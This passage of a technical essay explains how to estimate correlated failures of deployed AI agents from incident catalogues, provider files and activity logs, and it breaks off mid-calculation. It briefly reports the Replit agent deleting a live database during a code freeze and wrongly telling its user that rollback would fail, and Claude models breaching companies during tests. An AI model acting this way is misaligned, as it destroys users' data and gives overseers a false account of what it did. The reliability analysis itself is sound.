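# Estimating how AI agent failures are correlated from field incident data

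## What failure correlation is and why laboratory tests can miss it

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running code, querying databases and sending messages. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no agreed definition of the term. OpenAI's definition centers on a system doing tasks independently for its user, while Anthropic's centers on a model directing its own steps and tool use. Either definition is adequate for counting failures.

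Companies normally sell the same AI agent to many customers. The agent may fail for one customer on Tuesday and another on Friday for unrelated reasons, or it may fail for all of them on Tuesday. Failure correlation is a number that places an agent between these two extremes, and the natural way to estimate it is from the agent's past failures. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a deployed agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) still lists clustering models for agent event records as a research direction. The methods therefore have to come from fields that have counted linked failures for longer, such as industrial reliability and car recalls.

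### One incident at one customer

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies during a freeze on code changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation of development databases from live ones.

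The running instance of the agent that Lemkin used is an *agent copy*. Copies may share a model, instructions, tools and hosting. Lemkin, or SaaStr, is the *customer*, meaning the person or organisation running one or more copies. The deletion is an *incident*, meaning a recorded failure of a deployed agent with a time and at least one affected customer. Only one customer was affected, because the 1,190 companies in the database did not run the agent and so were not customers. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists a single incident, dated 18 July 2025, with SaaStr as the harmed party.

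It is better to estimate the correlation between customers than the correlation between copies. A customer with 50 copies contributes 1,225 pairs of copies, which may fail together just because the customer wrote a bad instruction.

Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder for agents than for pumps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route, or produce an acceptable-looking result that breaks an unstated rule. Two people who define failure differently will get different correlations from the same logs.

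The last basic term is *exposure*, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. One can measure it in customer-days or tasks run, and Pan and colleagues also mention task-hours and tool calls. They insist that a failure count without exposure is not a rate. For example, the Replit deletion by itself doesn't give a failure rate, because the number of opportunities for such a failure is unknown.

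### Two groups with the same failure rate

If 1,000 customers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a failure on any given day, an average of one customer per day has a failure. If the failures are independent, about 37% of days pass without any, and six or more occur on a given day with a probability of about 0.0006, or once every four or five years.

Now suppose that the agent always fails for all 1,000 customers at once, and that this happens on one day in 1,000, or about once every three years. The average rate is the same in both groups, one failure per 1,000 customer-days, so you can't distinguish them from the average alone.

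To put a number on the difference, give each customer an indicator that equals 1 if the customer has a failure in the time window (here a day) and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of a 1. The *failure correlation* ρ is the correlation between two customers' indicators in the same window:

ρ = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

The numerator is the excess of joint failures over what independence would produce. It is zero in the first group, so ρ = 0. In the second group both customers fail whenever one does, so P(both fail) = p and ρ = 1. Rearranging the formula shows that once one customer has failed, the chance that a given other customer fails in the same window is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, that chance is 1.1 per cent, eleven times the 0.1 per cent expected under independence, even though a correlation this small would be invisible on a scatter plot.

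The same ρ governs how much the daily total varies. If N is the number of customers that fail in a window, out of n, then

Var(N) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single customer's indicator. Multiplied by n, it gives the variance for independent customers, which is 0.999 in the example. The bracket corrects for dependence by adding, for each customer, a share ρ of one customer's variance for each of the n − 1 others. The bracket is 1 when ρ = 0, about 11 when ρ = 0.01, and n when ρ = 1, which raises the variance to 999. Because n multiplies ρ, even a weak correlation between pairs greatly increases the variance across a thousand customers. The formula assumes the same p for all customers; if the correlation differs between pairs, ρ is the average over pairs.

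For a given average failure rate, ρ determines the variance of the number of daily failures but not how many customers fail on the worst day. An insurer would therefore price the following two cases differently, even though both have 1,000 customers, an average failure rate of one in 1,000 and a ρ of 0.01. In the first case, some bad condition raises every customer's failure probability to about 3.2 per cent on one day in 100, and the probability is about 0.07 per cent on other days. About 32 customers fail on each bad day. In the second case, nearly all failures are independent, but once in 100,000 days all 1,000 customers fail at once.

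Second, ρ depends on the customers' own failure rates. If one customer fails on one day in 1,000 and another on one day in 100, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.31, even if the second fails on every day the first does. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports this problem in laboratory agents. Its statistic φ is the same correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, and the paper notes that such measures can reverse the apparent ranking of two conditions when the agents fail at different rates.

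### Common cause, contagion and coincidence

Failures can bunch in time for quite different reasons, and ρ by itself does not separate them.

A *common cause* is one condition that makes several customers' agents fail. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that an agent receives before any user's request) of its coding agent Claude Code to make its answers less wordy. In combination with other prompt changes, the line hurt coding quality on three different models, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. Not every session failed, but the chance of a poor result rose for many customers over the same four days, which is enough for a positive ρ, as in the example with one bad day in 100.

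*Contagion* means that one failure makes another more likely. Rabanser and colleagues describe how this happens among agents that read each other's output, where downstream agents can accept a single invented fact as a premise. Between customers, for example, a supplier's agent might enter a false delivery date, and its buyers' agents might then plan production around it. Checking the date before it spreads would protect the buyers, but withdrawing an update would not.

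Failures can also occur close together by *coincidence*, with no causal link. A few days after seeing Lemkin's posts about Replit, the software writer Vanlightly came across the case of Anurag Gupta, whose files the Gemini CLI agent had deleted. Different companies built the two agents and the events have no evident connection, but a reader who saw both in one week might well have suspected a wave of failures. Chance often produces such pairs, and among the 1,000 independent customers above, two or more fail on about one day in four.

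### What laboratory reliability metrics measure

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of an agent's reliability. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when a tool breaks, a data format changes or the user words the request differently. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and distinguishes the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. They ran 15 models, five times per task, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, and found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases. Each score describes one agent by itself, so it doesn't show whether failures coincide across customers. The outcome-consistency metric,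 for example, takes the share p̂ of successful runs on each task and averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, whereas an agent that solves every task 60 per cent of the time scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues consider the first far more manageable, and for a single customer they are right, since the customer can find the failing tasks and keep the agent away from them. But if 1,000 customers give the agent one of those failing tasks on the same day, the consistent agent fails for all of them, while the erratic one fails for about 400.

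Such tests also hold fixed most of what could make many customers fail together. The field changes at least five of these things for many customers at once:

- the model, when the provider ships an update;
- the system instructions, where even a minor edit can alter behaviour;
- shared tools, such as a search or payment service that changes its interface;
- hosting, which Rabanser and colleagues exclude on the ground that uptime belongs to the serving infrastructure and not to the agent's behaviour;
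- content that many agents read, such as a web page with false or hostile text.

Rabanser and colleagues inject tool faults with a probability of 0.2 and reformat the data that tools return. These tests measure how well one agent copes with a fault. No benchmark score shows how many customers encounter the fault in the same hour, because that depends on the deployment.

### Joint failure in tests and in the field

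In the Claude Code episode, tests missed a common cause of failure. The April prompt change was one of three faults that reached users that spring. Another was a bug of 26 March that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. All three faults lay in the software around the models, not in the models themselves (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), this was because staff were running different builds from the public, the 26 March bug appeared only in idle sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3 per cent drop in quality. A drop of that size still matters when it reaches every customer in the same week.

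Some experiments measure joint failure directly. In a preregistered evaluation of 18,000 missions, Bhardwaj and colleagues had two instances of one model work in sequence on the same missions. Both instances failed on 90 per cent of the missions where either failed, and φ was 0.916. Using a different model for the second instance reduced the association in all six comparisons, but changing the vendor as well brought no significant further reduction. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compares 48 programs written by coding agents and also rejects independence. The groups of programs that failed on the same inputs included programs written by different agents and in different programming languages. One likely reason for correlated failures is that separate models share many features. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) names overlapping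 training data, similar architectures and similar training methods, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) treats shared developer, base architecture and model size as correlates of similar errors.

The experiment gave both instances the same mission, so 0.916 is a correlation across tasks, whereas ρ between two customers is a correlation across time. The laboratory figure therefore shouldn't be used as ρ, which could be higher or lower. Two customers are mostly doing different things on a given day. If their tasks are unrelated and nothing about the agent changes, their failures may be close to independent from day to day, even though they use the same model. Two customers with entirely different models can still fail together if both agents depend on the same data centre.

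It is also hard to define "independent". *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on the chosen baseline and on the models and test items under study. If some questions are hard for every model, for instance, much of the agreement in errors comes from the difficulty of the questions. Similarly, in field data, if all customers use their agents heavily at the end of the month, more failures will occur then, and a baseline that ignores usage will count this as correlation.

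### Who needs the estimate

A provider needs ρ to decide how to release updates. If most joint failures follow updates, the provider can limit how many customers are affected at once by releasing each update to a few customers first and waiting before releasing it to the rest. InfoQ reports that Anthropic plans gradual rollouts and waiting periods.

A customer choosing a backup agent needs to know how strongly its failures are correlated with those of the main agent. If each agent fails on one day in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one day in a million. With a correlation of 0.01, both fail on about one day in 91,000. The usual method of multiplying the two failure rates therefore overstates the protection a backup provides, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that this happens precisely when the two components share a model.

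Correlation limits how much insurers can reduce their risk by selling more policies. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the share that fails on a given day falls towards ρp(1 − p) but never below it. With the same numbers, the standard deviation of that share stays above 0.3 per cent, three times the average failure rate, however large the pool. Regulators also have an interest in these extreme days, since an average rate cannot show whether one provider's fault could stop a whole industry's agents on a single day.

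Field data can in principle supply what laboratory tests leave out, but public incident catalogues record only disclosed failures. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) state in *The Agent Incident Registry* that their 487 records lack the deployment counts needed to calculate a failure rate. The details can also be unreliable. For example, the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) wrongly describes Lemkin's data loss as permanent. Providers have much better records, but even they can struggle to identify a common cause while it is still causing failures. The Claude Code faults affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules, and when Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March 2026, it could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

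## Which incident records exist and what each can support

Calculating ρ directly from its definition requires a grid with a row for each customer and a column for each day. A cell is 1 if that customer's agent failed that day, 0 if it ran without failing, and blank if the customer did not use the agent. No public catalogue of AI incidents has this form, and most lack the information to fill even part of the grid.

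An incident record's usefulness for estimating correlation depends on what each entry counts, how precise its timestamp is, whether different customers can be told apart, whether exposure is included, and who decides which incidents to include. Records differ so much on these points that the same month of failures could look strongly correlated in one and independent in another.

### Public catalogues

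In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group it called GTG-1002, apparently linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists the whole campaign as one incident with 34 reports. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain that a report is a source document, such as a news article, and an incident is the event that the reports describe. A count of failures should therefore use incidents, because extra press coverage adds reports without adding incidents. The campaign is one customer's misuse, however many organisations it harmed, because the hackers ran the agent and the targets did not.

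Dates are less reliable. The AI Incident Database has three separate incidents dated 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The tests went back as far as April, according to Anadolu Agency (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Someone who relied on the database's dates would count three incidents at one provider in one day. The incidents also happened during tests, so they are not failures at a customer. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event where possible, then the date harm first occurred, then a filing or first-report date, and the publication date only as a last resort. An editor's note may explain a date, but most notes are optional, so users of the data have to check the dates against the reports.

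Some entries name the customer, as with Lemkin and SaaStr. But under the guide, editors should give the narrowest accurate class of harmed party first and add a named person only when useful. The Replit entry also lists "developers using Replit in production environments" as harmed, and nobody can derive a count of harmed developers from that phrase.

The guide's *variant* category bears directly on common causes. A variant is a distinct incident that involves the same system as an earlier one and has substantially similar causes and harms. Two variants are good candidates for a shared cause, although they may occur months apart. The guide also allows both a record for a whole campaign and records for its parts, so counting every record would count some failures twice.

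To enter the database, an event must involve harm or a near miss that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify, and neither does routine inconvenience. This rule suits a catalogue of harms, but it means that a faulty update that makes an agent slightly worse for every customer may leave no entry. The Claude Code prompt change of April 2026 could easily have been such a case.

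AIAAIC is a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, curated by hand from public sources. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compares the fields of several catalogues and lists only a year for AIAAIC's dates, but a beginning and an ending date for the AI Incident Database. If AIAAIC still records only the year, it cannot show whether failures happened on the same day or even in the same month.

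The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk, cause and severity, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). It contains no incidents of its own. Its labels could help select a subset, such as severe incidents, but the subset would depend on who did the rating. In a pilot with ten incidents, two expert reviewers' severity ratings had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

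### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built their registry specifically for agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendor disclosures and press, legal and regulatory records, and found 602 candidates. They linked candidates that shared an identifier, a source or quotation, a vendor and date, or a similar title, and a curator reviewed every proposed link. Merging removed 115 duplicates and left 487 records, disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a retrievable source and a quotation that establishes the event. The team excluded another 52 leads because no retrievable source supported them.

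Most of the 487 records are not failures in the field. Of these, 199 are vulnerabilities or similar weaknesses reported through responsible disclosure, and 86 are research demonstrations. Only 5 of these 285 records involve harm to anyone. Another 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in real use.

The remaining 92 records are what Kumar and colleagues call safety failures, which no attacker provoked. They are the closest to ordinary agent failures, but they include physical systems that do not use generative AI. Only 38 involve generative systems in which the agent itself acted, a count I got by adding cells in the paper's breakdown by level of autonomy. That is about eight a year across all vendors, far too few to estimate how failures are correlated across customers of any one agent.

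The registry's disclosure dates would be a problem even with more records. They vary in precision, and a single security-research website is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in the paper's main sample. If the owner of such a site publishes a series of findings in one week, the registry will show a burst of records that reflects the site's publishing schedule.

Because the registry lacks deployment counts, Kumar and colleagues warn against using it to estimate failure rates, vendor risk or the effect of a safeguard. They also say that year-to-year changes reflect the mix of disclosures rather than a trend in risk. They compare the registry with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which also merges several reports of one event and whose operators say that voluntary reports cannot show how often incidents occur overall. Kumar and colleagues do not discuss ρ, but their warning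 applies to it because both probabilities in its formula are counts divided by exposure.

The labels call for caution for two more reasons. The second reviewer could see the first curator's labels while checking them, so the paper has no measure of independent agreement. The authors also declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells agent-security products.

### Why merging hides joint failures

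A record in the registry can stand for a single event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a vulnerability. A campaign gets one record regardless of how many victims, files or downloads it involved. This is the right rule for looking up cases. A developer who wants to know how agents have deleted production databases needs to see each case only once, and 200 near-identical entries from one bad release would make the others harder to find.

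The same rule removes the correlation one wants to estimate. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers who always fail together, the daily number of failures has a mean of 1 and a variance of 999. The *dispersion index* is the variance divided by the mean, and it is about 1 for rare independent failures at a constant rate. Here it is 999, so the failures are clearly not independent.

If the catalogue merges each joint failure into one record, it has a single entry on one day in 1,000 and none on other days, so the mean is 0.001, the variance is 0.000999 and the dispersion index is 0.999. The unmerged index for 1,000 fully independent customers with the same failure rate is also 0.999. Merging therefore makes perfect correlation look like independence, and also makes the agent look a thousand times more reliable.

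The remedy, in principle, is to keep the merged record and add the number of customers affected. Kumar and colleagues' mapping of candidates to records cannot provide this number, because three candidates merged into one record are three accounts of an event and may all concern the same customer.

### Incident files inside a cloud provider

Companies that host AI models have much fuller records, and two studies describe Microsoft's. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a service that runs language models for customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, though the exact number is withheld under company policy. Its breakdown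 of causes comes from a high-severity subset, whose size is also withheld.

| Study | Main causes of high-severity incidents |
|---|---|
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Inference engine (the software that runs the model) 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16%, operations 4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5%, customers' incorrect use 14.1%, operator error 12.7% |

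The percentages are hard to compare because the categories differ. These categories also sort incidents by the part that broke, whereas correlation depends more on what triggered the failure and how many customers it reached. A bad update, for example, can appear under configuration, code or operations. The repairs are a better hint of the trigger. Engineers ended 15.2 per cent of the incidents in Chen and colleagues' subset by rolling back a deployment or a configuration. A rollback helps only if a change caused the trouble, so changes probably caused at least that share.

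Ranganathan and colleagues report that 150 of the 156 incidents each hit only one endpoint, which is an address to which customers' software sends its requests. They take this as a sign of effective containment. But many customers can share an endpoint, so an incident confined to one endpoint may still have hit many customers. The number of customers behind each endpoint must also vary a good deal, because Microsoft isolated some endpoints for high-priority customers. The published figure therefore sets no useful limit on ρ.

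Restricting the records to high-severity incidents also biases the estimate upward. Chen and colleagues note that severe incidents typically affect numerous customers. If incidents are included because they affected many customers, the file will contain mostly joint failures, and an estimate from that file alone will be too high. Estimates from merged public catalogues are biased downward.

Microsoft could probably do much better with its own data. Ranganathan and colleagues measure the delay between an incident's onset and its detection, so the files must contain an onset time or an estimate of one. They also report that one customer's timeouts fell from 2.72 per cent of requests in February 2025 to 0.47 per cent in March. To calculate those rates, Microsoft must have counted the customer's timeouts and requests, which give a failure count and an exposure, close to a row of the grid. Confidentiality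 agreements prevented the researchers from sharing the raw data.

Internal incident files can also mislead. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the generative-AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, compared with 13.7 per cent for other cloud services. Of the incidents that monitors reported, 11 per cent were false alarms. If one oversensitive monitor covers many customers, its false alarms will arrive together and look like correlated failures.

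Late detection, by contrast, can make one joint failure look like several separate ones. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In about half, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. These silent failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. If a faulty update reaches 100 customers on a Monday and they notice it on different days over the next week, a record of detection dates will spread that one failure across several daily windows. Paul and Nandy also left out cloud outages and other external causes unless the system's own design made them worse. That suits a study of system design, but the excluded causes are among the most likely reasons for many customers to fail at once.

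### Outages and harmful actions

Outages are the easiest agent failures for outsiders to observe. Most large providers post disruptions on a status page with start and end times, but they choose which disruptions to post and usually omit how many customers were affected. Sites such as Downdetector collect complaints from users. These complaints don't depend on the provider admitting a fault, and they show to within minutes when trouble began. They don't identify customers, though. One company's employees might send 500 complaints and another's none, and some people will blame the agent when their own internet connection has failed.

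Both kinds of record mostly describe agents that could not work, whereas Lemkin's agent was working when it deleted his database. The same distinction matters for the Microsoft data, since about 74 per cent of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied produced a general server error. Chen and colleagues classify 49.8 per cent of their high-severity incidents as degraded performance and 35.7 per cent as failed deployments. The service returned an invalid result in only the remaining 14.5 per cent, and even those incidents concern what a model wrote, not what an agent then did with it.

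A high ρ for outages therefore doesn't establish a high ρ for harmful actions. When a data centre fails, all the customers who depend on it lose their agents in the same minute. An unwanted deletion also depends on the task, the permissions the customer granted and any safeguards around the database, and these differ between customers. Outages can reduce harmful actions, because an offline agent can't delete anything.

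Outages and harmful actions are not entirely separate, since some hosting faults change what an agent does. Chen and colleagues describe faulty processors that made models return gibberish. An agent acting on such output could do damage for many customers at once. This overlap is a reason to measure the correlation of outages and the correlation of harmful actions side by side, with a separate failure indicator for each. A single indicator would mostly measure outages, because they are more common.

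### Activity logs

The best data come from the logs an agent produces as it works. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes activity logs as records of some of an agent's inputs and outputs, useful for tracing an incident to its source. Combined logs from several agents could help model how a malfunction spreads between them, which a list of incidents cannot do. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and identifiers for the model or component.

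Unlike incident catalogues, logs also cover the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they provide the zeros in the grid as well as the ones, and the exposure. Logs do not label failures, so someone has to write a rule for recognising them and apply it in the same way to every customer. This is difficult because an agent can do damage while reporting success. The identifiers in the logs also have to link users to customers, or a company with 50 users will be counted as 50 customers.

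Logs often do not last long enough. Ezell and colleagues write that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detects a violation of its usage policies, and that it has agreed to store no data for some approved customers. *Visibility into AI Agents* mentions a Google provision that keeps logs for 72 hours, which is shorter than the 4.2 days it took to discover the silent failures that Paul and Nandy describe. Studying rare joint failures requires much longer records. If all customers fail together on one day in 1,000, a 30-day log has only about a 3 per cent chance of including such a day.

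Companies have good reasons to delete logs, which contain private conversations and cost money to store. But estimating ρ doesn't require the conversations, so before deleting the logs, a provider could reduce them to a daily table of each customer's task and failure counts and keep the table for years.

| Record | What one entry counts | Time | Customers told apart? | Exposure | Who decides what enters |
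|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An event or campaign | A day, sometimes that of disclosure | Sometimes by name, often only as a class | No | Editors, from public reports |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | A year, as of 2022 | Not systematically | No | Curators, from public sources |
| MIT tracker | An AI Incident Database incident | As in that database | As in that database | No | As in that database |
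| Kumar and colleagues' registry | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | Disclosure date, of varying precision | No count of those affected | No | A curator, from 17 kinds of source |
| Provider status pages | A service disruption | Start and end | No | No | The provider |
| User outage reports | A complaint | Minutes | No | No | Users |
| Microsoft's internal files | A service incident | Onset and detection | Internally, at least for some | Internally, as requests | Monitors, staff and customers |
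| Activity logs | An input, output or action | Exact timestamp | Yes, if identifiers link users to customers | Yes | The provider, through its retention rules |

### What reporting laws add

New laws could eventually open some of these private records, at least to regulators. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI. The Chinese rule makes companies report illegal content, which has little to do with agent failures such as deleting the wrong files.

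Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*), so reports on those systems are unlikely to accumulate soon. Many office and coding agents may never be classed as high-risk.

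The Act separately requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. According to Ezell and colleagues, the third draft of the accompanying code of practice said these reports should include the chain of events, as far as the provider can reconstruct it, and a root cause analysis. A good account of the chain of events would include the time of onset and perhaps the model version. Neither the account nor the analysis has to include the number of customers affected.

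California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to Wei and Heim, it requires developers of frontier models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state government, and the state to set up a hotline for the public. New York's RAISE Act also covers these developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Both laws focus on companies that develop the most capable models, so a smaller company that builds an agent on someone else's model may not have to report an incident, even if it has the only list of affected customers.

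Mandatory reports would have an advantage over catalogues, because a regulator could compare incidents across providers, whereas each provider sees only its own. But all these rules set some threshold of seriousness, and many small failures on the same day could each fall below it. Outsiders may also see little of the data. Ezell and colleagues expect investigations that use confidential data to remain restricted to regulators and similar bodies, and they call for partial public releases or periodic trend reports. Even a yearly release of anonymised daily counts would be more useful for estimating ρ than a large collection of detailed case histories.

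### The fields a usable record needs

Ezell and colleagues offer a good starting point. They want an incident report to state the exact model and system version and to identify each tool and its version. They also want developers to keep change logs for every new version, so that investigators can check whether a recent update introduced the problem. They wrote for people investigating the cause of a single incident, and their recommendations include neither exposure nor the number of customers affected. A record that can support an estimate of correlation needs at least:

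- a stable pseudonym for each customer, so that repeated failures at one customer don't look like failures at several;
- the time of onset, as a range if nobody knows it exactly, with the times of detection and reporting in separate fields;
- the exposure of every customer in every time window, including customers that had no failures;
- the type of failure, under a written rule that keeps outages apart from harmful actions;
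- the versions of the model, system instructions and tools in use at onset, and the hosting region;
- a common label for failures that seem to belong to one event, with a separate entry for each customer;
- how the failure came to light, whether through a monitor, the provider's staff or a customer's complaint.

Customer pseudonyms, onset times and exposure are enough to fill in the grid and calculate ρ. The versions and event labels help to explain the result, and records of how each failure was discovered help readers judge how many others went unrecorded. A provider that refuses to release data on individual customers could still publish how many customers used the agent each day and how many of them had a failure. With enough days, the variance formula gives an approximate average ρ, although nobody could tell from those totals whether the same few customers always failed together.

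## Preparing the data and testing for clustering

Before testing whether failures cluster in a provider's logs or incident files, an analyst has to decide which type of failure to count, how to count customers, which time to assign to each failure, what else to record about each customer, and how long a time window to use. The analyst should make these decisions before looking at when the failures happened, because someone who has already seen a bad week can easily and unintentionally pick the definitions that make it look worst.

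### From incident records to a table

Outages, unwanted deletions and wrong answers can have different correlations, so each analysis should cover one failure type, defined by a rule that two people can apply with the same result. This is achievable. Ranganathan and colleagues wrote a rulebook for sorting their 156 incidents into four categories, and their raters reached an agreement score of about 0.89 out of 1. Paul and Nandy reached 0.84 with 23 finer categories, but their 150 incidents average only six or seven per category, which is too few to test for clustering. Hiding dates and customer names from the labellers also helps, because someone who knows that ten customers complained on Tuesday may be readier to count an ambiguous eleventh complaint.

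The next step is to count affected customers. Each customer counts at most once per day, so if a customer's agent fails five times on Tuesday, that is one *customer-day failure*. Duplicate records of one customer's failure need merging, but merging records across customers would erase the joint failures. Duplicates can be numerous. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) built a registry of outages at AI providers and reduced 8,189 raw reports to 5,868 incidents. During one outage on 10 July 2026, the Chinese provider Moonshot opened 35 consecutive hourly tickets for its Kimi service.

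Each failure should be dated by its onset. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews recent incidents and finds that the events cluster in April to July 2026, but their disclosures cluster in July to September. In an Australian case, the event happened on 18 June, the developer detected it on 11 August and it was disclosed on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. Using the disclosure date would put that failure at the wrong end of a 100-day table. Wu sensibly uses the earliest reported start, whether it comes from the provider's first update or a later postmortem. If only a range is known, the analyst can place the failure at random within it, repeat the test many times and check whether the result holds.

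The table also needs exposure for every customer and day, so that days without use stay blank. In *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005) report that missing hospital data produced several highly significant but false outbreak signals in their first runs on New York City emergency department data.

Finally, each customer-day needs a list of the components in use: model version, system instructions, tools and hosting region. *Taxi* (2026), which describes a system for grouping agent runs by their behaviour, includes an example of why shared components matter. A cluster of near-identical authentication errors, all naming the same external service, led users to a revoked credential that had caused failures in many seemingly unrelated runs. The list should also cover days without failures, so that analysts can tell whether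 the failing customers shared a component more often than the rest did.

### Choosing the window

A longer window captures more joint failures that customers notice at different times, but it also captures more coincidences. Trying several windows and reporting the best result is worse than choosing one that is too short or too long, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Three window lengths and three failure types make nine tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37 per cent.

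*Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) explains its choice of window unusually well. The study covered a year of failures in tens of Google storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 nodes (programs that manage the disks on one machine), and counted only failures that lasted at least 15 minutes. It grouped failures into *bursts* rather than fixed time windows, which would separate a failure at 23:59 from one at 00:01. A failure joins a burst if it starts within a set gap of the previous one, so a long chain of failures can form one burst even when the first and last are far apart.

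They set the gap at 120 seconds for three reasons. The monitoring system checked each node at shorter intervals than this, so a smaller gap might have separated failures that coincided. The gap was also less than a tenth of the average time Google needed to restore a lost piece of data, so failures within it were practically simultaneous for the system. And the share of failures in bursts of ten or more nodes barely rose when they widened the gap further.

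With this gap, 37 per cent of failures belonged to a burst of at least two nodes. Ford and colleagues calculated that an unrelated failure would land in a burst 8.0 per cent of the time, and concluded that close to 37 per cent of failures were correlated. That is slightly too high, because if 8 per cent of the unrelated failures are in bursts by chance, the correlated share is nearer 32 per cent. The overestimate is almost zero for bursts of ten or more nodes, which an unrelated failure joins only 0.068 per cent of the time.

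The same reasons can guide the choice of window for agents, though for most failure types it will be hours or days. The window should be no shorter than the precision of the onset times, and short compared with the time the provider or customer needs to respond. The third reason requires some care, because an analyst who checks how the result changes with the gap sees the result while choosing the window. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the window on an earlier stretch of data and testing on a later one.

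### Two hundred customers over a hundred days

In an invented data set, 200 customers use the same agent every day for 100 days. The window is one day, and 60 customer-days have a failure of the chosen type. On 70 days no customer has a failure, on 21 days one does, and on 6 days two do. On the remaining three days, 5, 8 and 14 customers have failures.

The average is 0.6 failures per day, and each customer has a failure probability of 60/20,000 = 0.003 per day. If failures were independent and the probability constant, the daily counts would closely follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, unrelated events:

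| Customers failing on a day | Days observed | Days expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 54.9 |
| 1 | 21 | 32.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 or more | 3 | 0.04 |

Chance alone would produce about ten days with exactly two failures, so the six in the data are no evidence of a link. The three days with five or more failures are evidence of one, since chance would produce only 0.04 such days on average.

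The dispersion index is the variance of the daily counts in the table divided by their mean, 0.6. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 294, and dividing by 99 (one less than the number of days) gives a variance of 2.97. The index is therefore 2.97/0.6 = 4.95. If failures were independent, it would be about 1, and in 95 per cent of data sets of this size it would lie between roughly 0.74 and 1.30.

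The *pair ratio* counts pairs of customers instead. A day with k failures contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs of customers that failed together. The six days with two failures contribute 6 pairs, and the three worst days contribute 10, 28 and 91, which makes 135. Under independence, each of the 19,900 possible pairs of customers fails together on a given day with probability 0.003², so the expected number over 100 days is

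19,900 × 100 × 0.003² = 17.9

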